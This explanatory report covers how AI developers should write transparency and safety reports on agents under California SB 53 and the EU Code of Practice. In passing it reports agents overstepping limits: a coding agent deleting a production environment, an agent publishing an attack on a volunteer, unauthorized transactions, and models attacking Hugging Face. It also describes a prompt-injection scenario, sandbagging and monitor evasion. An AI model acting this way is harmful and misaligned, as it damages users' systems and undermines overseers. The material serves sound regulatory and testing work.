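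The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are required only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that this model had not demonstrated such autonomy. In the system card, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

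The text favours The Midas Project's reading, because the entry that imposes the requirement does not make it conditional on autonomy. The explanation of the risk gives some support to OpenAI's reading, since it suggests why the company wanted the safeguard. However, a company that wants a condition to limit a commitment can easily write it in.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. In OpenAI's own test, the model passed 80% of the simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor. A pass meant at least one success in 16 attempts. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested improved autonomy over long tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard security problems over tens of hours.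 But the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks from Irregular.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty differently for the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it cited a lack of evidence that the model had the ability. If OpenAI had applied the cautious rule to autonomy too, it would probably have needed the safeguards. It was already monitoring internal use, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

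The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. Nolan's July article on the dispute, written after the attack on Hugging Face, mentioned no finding or penalty. Tyler Johnston, The Midas Project's founder, argued then that the models in that attack plainly had long-range autonomy. Those models were newer, so the attack does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

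A developer can avoid much of this trouble by writing any condition about autonomy into the requirement and naming the test that determines whether a model meets that condition. It should also settle the wording before release. SB 53 requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI presented its note in the system card as a clarification, but critics could call it a change in the rule.

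### A second framework and missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address legal requirements. It commits the company to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged three violations.

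If OpenAI assessed the models under the new framework but left the results out, it may have breached the duty to summarize them. If it never made the assessments, it may have breached the duty to follow its framework. OpenAI said it was confident in its compliance. It described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the new framework as explaining how its practices align with regulation. It did publish assessments under the older framework. But that framework has no loss-of-control assessment, according to The Midas Project, and this category may be the most important one for an agent.

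A developer with two frameworks can prevent this confusion with a short table in the system card. The table would list each assessment that the legal framework requires, with its result and the page where it appears.

### Redactions and records

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. In a report on an agent, the obvious details to redact are working attack steps and the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard.

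Because SB 53 requires only summaries, a developer can also leave details out from the start. The five-year rule does not clearly apply to those details, since nothing was redacted. A thin report may therefore leave a smaller legal record than a detailed but redacted one. In either case, it is good practice to keep the trajectories behind every reported result for five years. OpenAI took a middle course for its cyber safeguards by publishing a summary of an internal report and explaining that it had withheld details that could help attackers.

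### Penalties and other laws

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a flawed test behind several reports could lead to one penalty or many.

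SB 53 does not remove remedies under other laws, and California's largest case so far over agent testing relies on those laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation, court orders and the surrender of profits. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

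The suit matters to anyone who writes a transparency report, because the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. A sentence in a system card could become evidence in such a case, and SB 53's good-faith exception applies only to SB 53's own ban. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given how OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes foreseeability. A developer whose tests show that an agent attacks systems outside its task will find it hard to claim that such an attack was unforeseeable.

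### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York and Illinois require essentially the same transparency report. The biggest practical difference is that New York's framework duty includes the words "in detail". A California framework might state only that the company tests models "in agentic settings where appropriate". In New York, the developer would be safer explaining which settings it tests, what results would cross a threshold and what it would do then. Since the report summarizes assessments made under the framework, a more detailed framework should produce a more informative report.

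Illinois also exempts access for research, so a developer does not deploy a model under Illinois law by letting a university use an agent mainly to study how people work with it. California might require a report for the same arrangement.

The two states' disclosure statements and higher penalties for repeat violations, and the Illinois audits, do not change what the transparency report must contain. A developer can write one report for all three states by following New York's standard for the framework and California's narrower exemption.

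### Are the summaries too thin?

In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature gave one reason to require more detail. It said voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", according to the copy in AGORA. The act made reporting mandatory but did little to standardize it. It allows one developer to report an agent's success rate over 1,000 runs and another to write a single paragraph of conclusions, which a reader cannot compare. Johnston told Nolan that the law's minimum requirements are very low, since a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

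The duty to follow one's own framework can also discourage detail, because specific promises are easier to break. A company that promises four risk ratings for every model violates its framework if it omits any of them, while a promise to "consider relevant risks" is much harder to violate.

The argument for light requirements is that the technology changes quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave the public exposed. It defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first, because the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives government the means to check their claims. A statute that named specific tests could soon be out of date. OpenAI added new network-attack scenarios to its cyber tests three times in about six months, for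 GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex.

Cost is another objection. Kimura, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that spending on teams, technology and review committees slows development and could become a "moat" that protects established companies from newer ones. This is a reasonable argument against extending the full duties to small developers, but a weaker one against asking more of large developers, because SB 53 already requires the risk summaries only from companies with revenue above $500 million.

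Lawmakers could make reports easier to compare by requiring each summary to identify the model version, the scaffold, the permissions and the number of runs. Developers would still choose their own tests, and publishing these details would take little work because developers need to record them anyway. Ziosi and colleagues treat the right level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make.

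### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law on the same subject. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empts it, or where the act strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

The federal executive order against burdensome state AI laws does not by itself repeal SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, and an agency that sues under it still has to persuade a court. In September 2025, the Federal Communications Commission published a notice of inquiry, which collects comments and creates no binding rule. The notice suggested that the commission might use its own powers to pre-empt state AI laws. California's attorney general and 23 others opposed the idea that December, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

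In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that California was still implementing SB 53 and that federal policy remained unsettled. A developer that skipped a transparency report because it expected Congress or a court to remove the requirement would take a legal risk. The same risk begins in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027.

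## What the European Union requires in a Model Report

The EU's Model Report is much more detailed than California's transparency report, but the public sees at most a summary of it. For agents, the main difference from California is that the Code of Practice specifies how to test. Developers have to give the model scaffolds and tools like those that users and attackers will have.

### The duty in Article 55 and the voluntary Code

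Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties are binding, but Article 55 does not mention a Model Report. The report comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote it as independent experts, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

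The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so a signatory with a complete Model Report may still have to defend its tests. This is more cautious than *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which says that following the Code gives a provider a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would mean that regulators start by assuming compliance.

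*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, lists 21 signatories of all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list. Many of the smaller signatories may never write a Model Report, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

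A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 and must show by other adequate means that it meets them. It doesn't have to call its evidence a Model Report or follow the Code's order, but it would still be wise to include the same content, since the AI Office is likely to use the Code for comparison. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its chapters another way.

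### How rules for models reach agents

Recital (b) of the Safety and Security chapter limits the chapter to models "and not AI systems", and an agent is a system. But the recital also states that risk assessment should include the surrounding system as far as it is reasonably foreseeable. This means the system's architecture, the other software into which someone may integrate the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. Recitals mainly guide how the commitments are interpreted, but the appendices set out specific work to implement this one.

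In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a model as including its different versions, such as "versions with access to different tools". Under the Code, better tools can therefore call for an updated Model Report even if the weights stay the same. Under California's law, it is unclear whether a new scaffold around unchanged weights calls for a new report.

Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of systemic risk, which signatories consider when they identify a model's risks. Many of them describe agents:

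- **Capabilities:** operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using tools (including operating a computer) and evading human oversight.
- **Propensities:** unreliable performance, harmful resistance to changes in its goals, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems.
- **Affordances and context:** access to tools, computing power or physical systems, the ability to run at scale, the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems.

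Another propensity on the list is "lawlessness", which includes acting without reasonable regard for people's legally protected interests. An agent that books a dangerously hot bath for a pregnant woman, as in the errand described earlier, would arguably show this propensity. One such booking is not a systemic risk, but the same disregard could be one in an agent with access to a power grid.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. California's list of incident types does not include harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure.

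The Code leaves more to judgement than California's law because it has no equivalent of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Under the Code, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market and be able to spread at scale. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. A developer could normally leave such an accident out of its California report, but a signatory of the Code would at least have to consider whether its model could cause a larger one.

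A model's agentic ability can determine whether Article 55 applies to it. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as having systemic risk. In California, whether the law covers a model depends only on the number of computing operations used to train it.

### Testing with the tools that users and attackers will have

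Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability in a test. It requires at least state-of-the-art methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among providers. Testers may need to adjust the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget, or train the model further. They also have to reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it could.

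The tests must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and the model's expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". To work out the expected use, the developer looks at the products that it or others are planning or considering for the model. It also looks at how similar models are already used, unless it doesn't know of those uses or can rule them out for its own model.

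Suppose a developer is about to release a model that will run its own coding agent. Customers used the previous model to book appointments and make payments, and the developer expects criminals to try network attacks. It would need at least three settings:

1. the coding agent's own scaffold, with the terminal access that users will have;
2. a scaffold with e-mail and payment tools, like the ones its customers built;
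3. an attack scaffold as good as one that a capable criminal group could build, with enough time and computing power to use it.

Each setting is relevant only to the systemic risks that could arise there. The payment scaffold, for example, would help the developer assess the risk of large-scale fraud but would be of little use for assessing the risk of biological weapons.

"Similar models" can include competitors' models. If a developer knows that people widely run a rival model in an open agent scaffold on their own computers, it can't leave out that setting merely because it doesn't sell such a product. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a case from February 2026 in which an agent using OpenClaw, one such scaffold, published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its software contribution.

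Appendix 3.1 requires tests to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. Testers can support it with enough runs, repeated tests under different conditions and close inspection of trajectories. External validity means the result is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. The glossary suggests documenting the test environment and how it differs from the real world. For an agent, that could mean stating that the test mailbox held 50 messages when a real one holds thousands, or that the simulated network had no defenders. A result is reproducible if others can get it again with the same inputs, code and conditions, so they need the scaffold as well as the model version.

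Appendix 3.3 covers safeguards. The more a developer's decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the developer has to test it, including under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The appendix does not name prompt injection, but it would probably count if the developer relies on the model to ignore hostile web pages. Testers also have to consider whether anyone has already got round the safeguard and how likely it is to become less effective.

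If a developer's case for release depends on people approving the agent's risky actions, the developer would need to test more than the model's refusals. It would also need to know how often reviewers catch harmful actions and whether the agent can act without asking them.

### The contents of the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out what the report must contain. They apply to each model, though a developer may cover several models in one report if the assessment of one cannot be understood without the others. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

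#### The model and its intended behaviour (Measure 7.1)

The developer describes the model's architecture, training, capabilities, propensities and affordances, and the versions of the model that the developer offers or uses. It also describes the model's past and expected uses. These include developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, so the report has to cover some agents that run inside the company.

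The report must also contain or link to a model specification, which states the principles the model should follow, how it should rank different kinds of instructions and which topics it should refuse. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* presents the company's public Model Spec as a way to see how OpenAI shapes model behaviour. For an agent, the ranking of instructions matters most. The specification should make clear what the model should do when a user's instructions conflict with those from a web page or another agent.

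The developer must also provide the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. The Code refers to a single system prompt, but a company may have one for its chat app and another for its coding agent. Since small changes in these instructions can greatly change how often an agent makes forbidden tool calls, it makes sense to provide each prompt and identify which tests used it. Customers who build their own agents write their own prompts, which the developer may never see.

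#### Reasons for release (Measure 7.2)

The developer must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and explain its safety margin. The margin has to allow for the possibility that testers underestimated the model or that someone will defeat a safeguard. The report also describes how the developer made its decision and whether outsiders influenced it.

The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For an agent, one condition might be that customers can remove the approval step for commands that affect other companies' computers. A vague condition such as "a significant change in risk" would be less useful, because nobody could tell when it had been met. The stated conditions also help determine when the developer must update the report under Measure 7.6.

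#### Assumptions, results and samples (Measure 7.3)

A developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties about how others will use the model and build it into systems. A useful explanation would list the tools and permissions the developer expects customers to grant, and which combinations of them the developer didn't test.

The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the developer describes the tasks, method, scoring and elicitation, as well as the access and resources its testers had. It compares scores across model versions and test settings, and with human performance where that applies. An average score for "agentic tasks" would not be enough if the model was safe in one scaffold and dangerous in another.

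The developer must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. This comparison shows how much of the safety depends on measures that an attacker might remove or a customer might switch off. The American state laws do not expressly require it.

Finally, the report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, "such as completions, generations, and/or trajectories". This wording does not strictly require trajectories for agents, but the samples are meant to let others interpret the results independently, and an agent's final message may not show what it did. Five full trajectories would let the AI Office check whether the tasks were realistic, the tools worked and the scoring was sensible.

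Five samples are too few to reveal rare failures. If an agent takes a harmful action in 1% of runs, the chance that five random trajectories include one is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.05

The AI Office would need 299 trajectories for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The Code partly addresses this problem by also requiring developers to include particular trajectories that materially inform the understanding of a risk, and to supply a sufficiently large random sample if the Office asks. Developers should therefore keep all the trajectories and record how they drew the five, so that the Office can check that nobody picked the best ones.

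The measure also covers the safeguards and their limitations, the model's security, and the developer's plans for the model over the next six months.

#### Outside reports and wider changes (Measures 7.4 and 7.5)

The developer must include available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why no outside evaluator took part. It must also report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape, such as a new training method that makes powerful models much cheaper to build.

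One of the Code's examples is a chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) that is harder for people to read. This matters for agents because many monitors use that reasoning to spot harmful plans. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes a report by the news outlet Rapporteur that the Commission has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic, outside the Model Report, for information about safety incidents and about claims that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

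### What is public and what is confidential

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may redact only what national security laws require. If the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must provide an interim version without delay. The interim version contains the reasons for release and any wider changes in risk, but need not include the test results. For up to three weeks, the Office may therefore have the developer's conclusions without most of the evidence.

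Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary describes the assessment results and safeguards at a high level, and the developer may remove sensitive commercial information or details that would weaken a safeguard. Signatories don't need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. To qualify, a model must have no known differences in affordances that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. Equal benchmark scores are therefore not enough if the developer has given the newer model much more powerful tools.

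Some documentation stays with the developer unless the AI Office asks for it. Measure 10.1 requires developers to keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, the evaluations, the safeguards and how the model is integrated into AI systems for at least ten years after the model's release. Developers have to describe integrations only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them.

That limit is reasonable, since a developer can't describe software it has never seen. But it could give developers a reason not to ask their customers what they build. Recital (b) partly counters this, because a use can be reasonably foreseeable even if the developer knows of no customer who has tried it. It is good practice for a developer to record how it looked for integrations, for example by surveying customers or analysing which tools they connect.

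### When another company builds the agent

In the dentist errand, a small company built the appointment agent on a rented model. If the model's developer has signed the Code, it has to test the model with similar tools where they are relevant to a systemic risk, but it does not have to test the small company's agent. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* warns that a model provider's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model.

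The small company may count as the provider of an AI system, but this brings few duties unless the system is high-risk. An appointment agent probably isn't, although an agent that helps decide who gets into a university would be. The company may have to tell the dental practice that it is dealing with an AI, because transparency rules for systems that interact with people have applied since August 2026. Even for high-risk agents, most requirements start only in December 2027 or August 2028. So perhaps nobody has to write a safety report on the agent that actually sends the e-mails and makes the payments.

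Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully foresee risks that arise only from a particular combination of scaffold, tools and surroundings, so risk management has to continue after an agent goes into use. The company that knows those surroundings best knows less about the model than its provider does. It can ask for the basic model documentation required by the Code's separate Transparency chapter, and OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page directs customers to a form for such requests. But the Code gives it no right to see the Model Report, which contains the trajectories and the list of untested assumptions.

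A recent amendment to the AI Act helps when a company adapts a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The system's original provider must then cooperate by supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

Monitoring after release can also inform testing. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German trade press, reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that this monitoring can include analysing actual use. If the analysis shows that customers are connecting a model to industrial controls, the developer can add that setting to its tests.

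The gap is much smaller when the developer sells the agent itself. In a policy brief for Mila, a Canadian AI institute, Nugteren points out that different actors may be responsible for the model, the agent application and its operation. The brief gives Anthropic's Claude Code as an example of a model combined with other components. Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, so it can test them together. The Code also requires signatories to monitor their models inside their own products.

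### Does the AI Act fit agents?

The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents", so the rules for models and systems apply to agents. It calls this position preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) likewise refers to issues that the existing framework addresses in principle but that need dedicated analysis in practice.

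Gardhouse and Oueslati agree that the Act applies to agents in principle, but argue that it falls short in practice. Much of their criticism concerns the rules for high-risk systems. For example, the Act requires these systems to be accurate, but accuracy is hard to measure when an agent's task has no single correct outcome. The Act also requires a way to stop a system, but stopping an agent may be too late if it has already completed a payment. These problems are serious but don't directly affect the Model Report.

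Three of their questions concern what a developer must do to assess "foreseeable" use in agents, what adequate protection against loss of control would look like, and who should address harm that arises only when several agents interact. The Code lists collusion between AI systems as a source of risk, and its examples of safeguards include ways to identify agents and special protocols for communication between them. But it does not settle who is responsible when agents from three developers cause harm together.

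The law covers agents, as the Commission says, but the critics are right that a developer can't always tell how much work is enough. Until the AI Office gives clearer guidance, the safest course is to list the agent uses the developer considered foreseeable, say which it tested and explain why it left out the others, so that the AI Office can challenge a specific decision.

Critics also object that the Office depends on what developers tell it. According to Uuk, an open letter from several groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results. One of the groups was The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati both work, so the letter is not fully independent of their views. The criticism is still fair, because developers design the tests, run most of them and draw the random samples.

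### The Model Report beside California's transparency report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves both as the company's framework under California law and as the public summary of its EU framework. A developer can similarly combine its EU and California reports on an individual model. It is easier to write the Model Report first and then prepare a public version, adding the basic facts California requires and checking the assessments against the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The public version should not sound more reassuring than the confidential one, since SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

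| | EU Model Report under the Code | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties | Required by statute |
| Readers | AI Office; a public summary where necessary | The public |
| Due | By the time the model goes on the market; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model |
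| Uses | Past and expected uses, including work on other models | Intended uses and restrictions on use |
| Intended behaviour | Model specification and system prompt | No such item |
| Risks covered | Four named risks and any other systemic risks identified | Catastrophic risks, for large developers |
| Scaffold and tools in tests | Must match likely misuse and expected use | Depends on the developer's framework |
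| Tests of safeguards under attack | Required where the release decision depends on them | Depends on the developer's framework |
| Results | All relevant results, with methods and scoring | Summary, for large developers |
| Raw evidence | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | None |
| Reasons for release | Detailed justification, safety margin and conditions under which it would fail | No separate item |
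| Outside evaluators | Available reports, or reasons for having no evaluator | Extent of their involvement, for large developers |
| Integration into agents | Assumptions in the report; known integrations on file | No such item |
| Record keeping | Additional documentation for at least ten years | Unredacted information for five years, if the developer redacts the published report |

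## Describing the agent and deciding what to test

A developer has to know what an agent can access before deciding how to test it. The developer first lists the uses it offers or can foresee, then records the agent's affordances in each. From these facts, it writes scenarios that end in a named harm and chooses the configurations in which to test them.

### Listing the uses

The state laws require a statement of intended uses, but such a statement can be true and still too broad to test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has an appendix on dots, agents that run continuously on the company's flagship model. OpenAI introduces them as "built to handle everything", which gives testers nothing specific to test. The appendix then explains that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, does recurring work, contacts its user by text message, e-mail and Slack, and often delegates work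 to other agents. Testers can use these details to identify situations to test. For example, a dot will read e-mails from strangers and may still be working after its user has withdrawn permission, and OpenAI tested both situations.

A use is described specifically enough when a tester can identify an action the agent should not take. "Helps with administration" is too vague, but with "issues refunds of up to $200 without approval", a tester can set up a refund request that the agent should reject.

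### Recording the affordances

For each use, the developer records eight things. The table fills them in for the appointment agent from the dentist errand, with invented figures.

| Item | Example entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calendar, e-mail, web browser, payment card | Scaffold |
| Permissions | Reads the whole inbox, writes to any address, pays up to $50 per errand | Scaffold |
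| Network access | Any website | No limit |
| Memory | Notes on each customer, kept between errands | Scaffold |
| Run length | Up to 200 steps over three days | Scaffold |
| Parallel copies | Up to 5,000 | Limit on the company's account |
| Human approval | Customer approves payments above $20 | Instruction to the model |
| Monitoring | A second model checks payments but not e-mails | Software outside the agent |

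If customers can change an entry, the developer should record the whole range. For example, if a customer can raise a $50 payment limit to $5,000, the effective limit is $5,000.

The last column separates software limits from instructions that the model may fail to follow. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), an early safety report on a specific agent, contains examples of both. ChatGPT agent had web browsers, a terminal and access to accounts such as Google Drive. Software restricted what the terminal could download, and OpenAI switched off the agent's memory so that an injected instruction could not extract data from it. But OpenAI relied on training to make the agent ask the user before it bought something or sent an e-mail. The agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate, and in at least 99.9% of critical cases such as payments.

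The developer should keep the agent's standing instructions with the inventory, since they set many of its limits. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, interprets the Code as requiring both the system prompts of all the developer's own products that use the model and any intended limits on autonomy that are relevant to systemic risk.

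### What developers publish about their agents

Few developers publish this much. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) built the first public database of deployed agents, *The AI Agent Index*, and found ample information about capabilities but little about safety. For the latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) screened 95 candidates and selected 30 prominent general-purpose agents. Each could make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer.

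Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields per agent, using only public information up to 31 December 2025. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of them sent substantive comments. Of the 1,350 fields, 227 remained empty. Gaps were much more common in the safety category, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty.

| Public information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
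| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Agent-specific system card | 4 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because the Claude Code entry cites parts of the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a case study in the same paper lists only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having dedicated cards. The AI Agent Index website also compares just the 13 agents with the most advanced autonomy, four of which disclose safety tests of the agent.

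These counts measure disclosure, so an empty field means that the researchers found nothing public. The developer may well have run tests without publishing them. The Index also excludes single-domain agents and agents that companies use only internally.

### Autonomy levels and agent cards

Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy on a five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, which defines each level by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work; at level 2, a collaborator who shares the planning and the tasks; at level 3, a consultant whom the agent asks for input during longer work; and at level 4, an approver who steps in only when the agent gets stuck. At level 5, the user can only observe.

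The scale measures how much supervision a use allows, but not what the agent could damage. A level 5 agent that sorts holiday photos is safer than a level 2 agent that can edit hospital records. One product can also cover several levels. Claude Code ranges from level 1 to level 4, depending partly on whether the user has switched on automatic approval, so a single rating would be of little use without a note of that setting.

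An agent card is a standard form that describes one agent. The Index's version covers what the agent can read and change, its memory, approval rules, monitoring, stop controls, sandboxing and safety tests. These fields cover most of the inventory but leave out the number of parallel copies, the maximum run length and risk scenarios. Completed fields average 14 words, which is enough to record that a sandbox exists but not to explain how anyone tested it.

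Cards also go out of date when a developer replaces the model inside an agent. OpenAI's July 2025 system card describes ChatGPT agent as a model in the same family as o3, but the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists GPT-5.1 and several other models as available. A reader can't assume that the July results apply to those models.

None of the frontier laws requires an autonomy rating or an agent card. Both are useful summaries for a system card, but a tester needs the full inventory.

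### Writing scenarios

A scenario connects the inventory to a harm. It describes what starts the trouble, which affordances allow it to continue, which safeguards have to fail, and who suffers what loss. A statement such as "The model could be misused for cyberattacks" leaves out all of these details.

Suppose a developer sells an agent that maintains company servers. The agent has administrator rights, installs software from the internet and runs at 2,000 firms. One scenario might read:

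*An attacker hides instructions in the release notes of a popular software package. Agents that read the notes during an update delete the backups and encrypt the disks. At an average loss of $600,000 per firm, the damage comes to $1.2 billion.*

Each step suggests something to measure. Testers can count how often the agent follows instructions in release notes, whether it can delete backups without approval and how often the monitor stops it in time. If the agent follows 2% of the attacks, approval fails to stop 10% of those and the monitor misses 20% of the rest, the share of attacks that succeed is:

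0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004

That is one attack in 2,500, but only if the safeguards fail independently. The same text may manipulate both the agent and a monitor built on the same model, so testers should also run the scenario from start to finish.

In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI grouped the agent's risks into prompt injection, mistakes and harmful requests, and listed the safeguards against each. This was a good start, since readers could see which safeguard addressed which risk. But the harms were fairly general, and some of the tests were small. For example, the agent passed all eight manual tasks that checked whether it would share sensitive data by mistake. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

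The tests of dots in 2026 follow much more closely from what the agent can do. Because a dot works for long periods, its permissions may change during a task. OpenAI therefore built 49 test episodes with a change partway through. The dots passed 45 of them, including all 17 with an explicit change in permission. In another test, the dots worked through a series of related tasks in which what was allowed often changed without the user mentioning it. Moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. No run contained a severe violation.

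These results also show why "run length" needs a precise definition. OpenAI separately tested whether the model respected warnings when its simulated time budget ranged from four minutes to a year, and the failure rate stayed between 15% and about 17%. The two tests aren't directly comparable because they measured different failures. Still, a developer that varied only the time budget could easily miss a problem that grows with the number of tasks.

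### Choosing the configurations

An agent with six settings that customers can switch on or off has 2^6 = 64 configurations, which is usually too many to test thoroughly. The scenarios reduce the number to test, because a setting matters only if it affects a step in one of them.

#### The bare model or the shipped product

Every agent test needs some scaffold, so testing the "bare model" means testing it without the product's filters, monitors and safety instructions. This shows how the agent may behave if an attacker or a customer removes them. Testing the shipped product shows what ordinary users will experience.

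The difference can be large. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with and without its confirmation policy, the instructions that tell an agent when to ask the user. GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor.

| Model and outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol: any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol: unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
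| GPT-6 Astra: any misaligned outcome | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra: unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection against unauthorized transactions came from a policy, a set of instructions that customers might not include in their own scaffolds. Astra depended on the policy much less. If OpenAI had published only the results with the policy, readers could not have known about this difference.

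Results for the bare model don't show how often attacks would succeed against the product. For example, ChatGPT agent resisted only 67% of the injection attacks that required it to fetch sensitive data, but OpenAI notes that this figure covers the model's behaviour and not the full set of protections.

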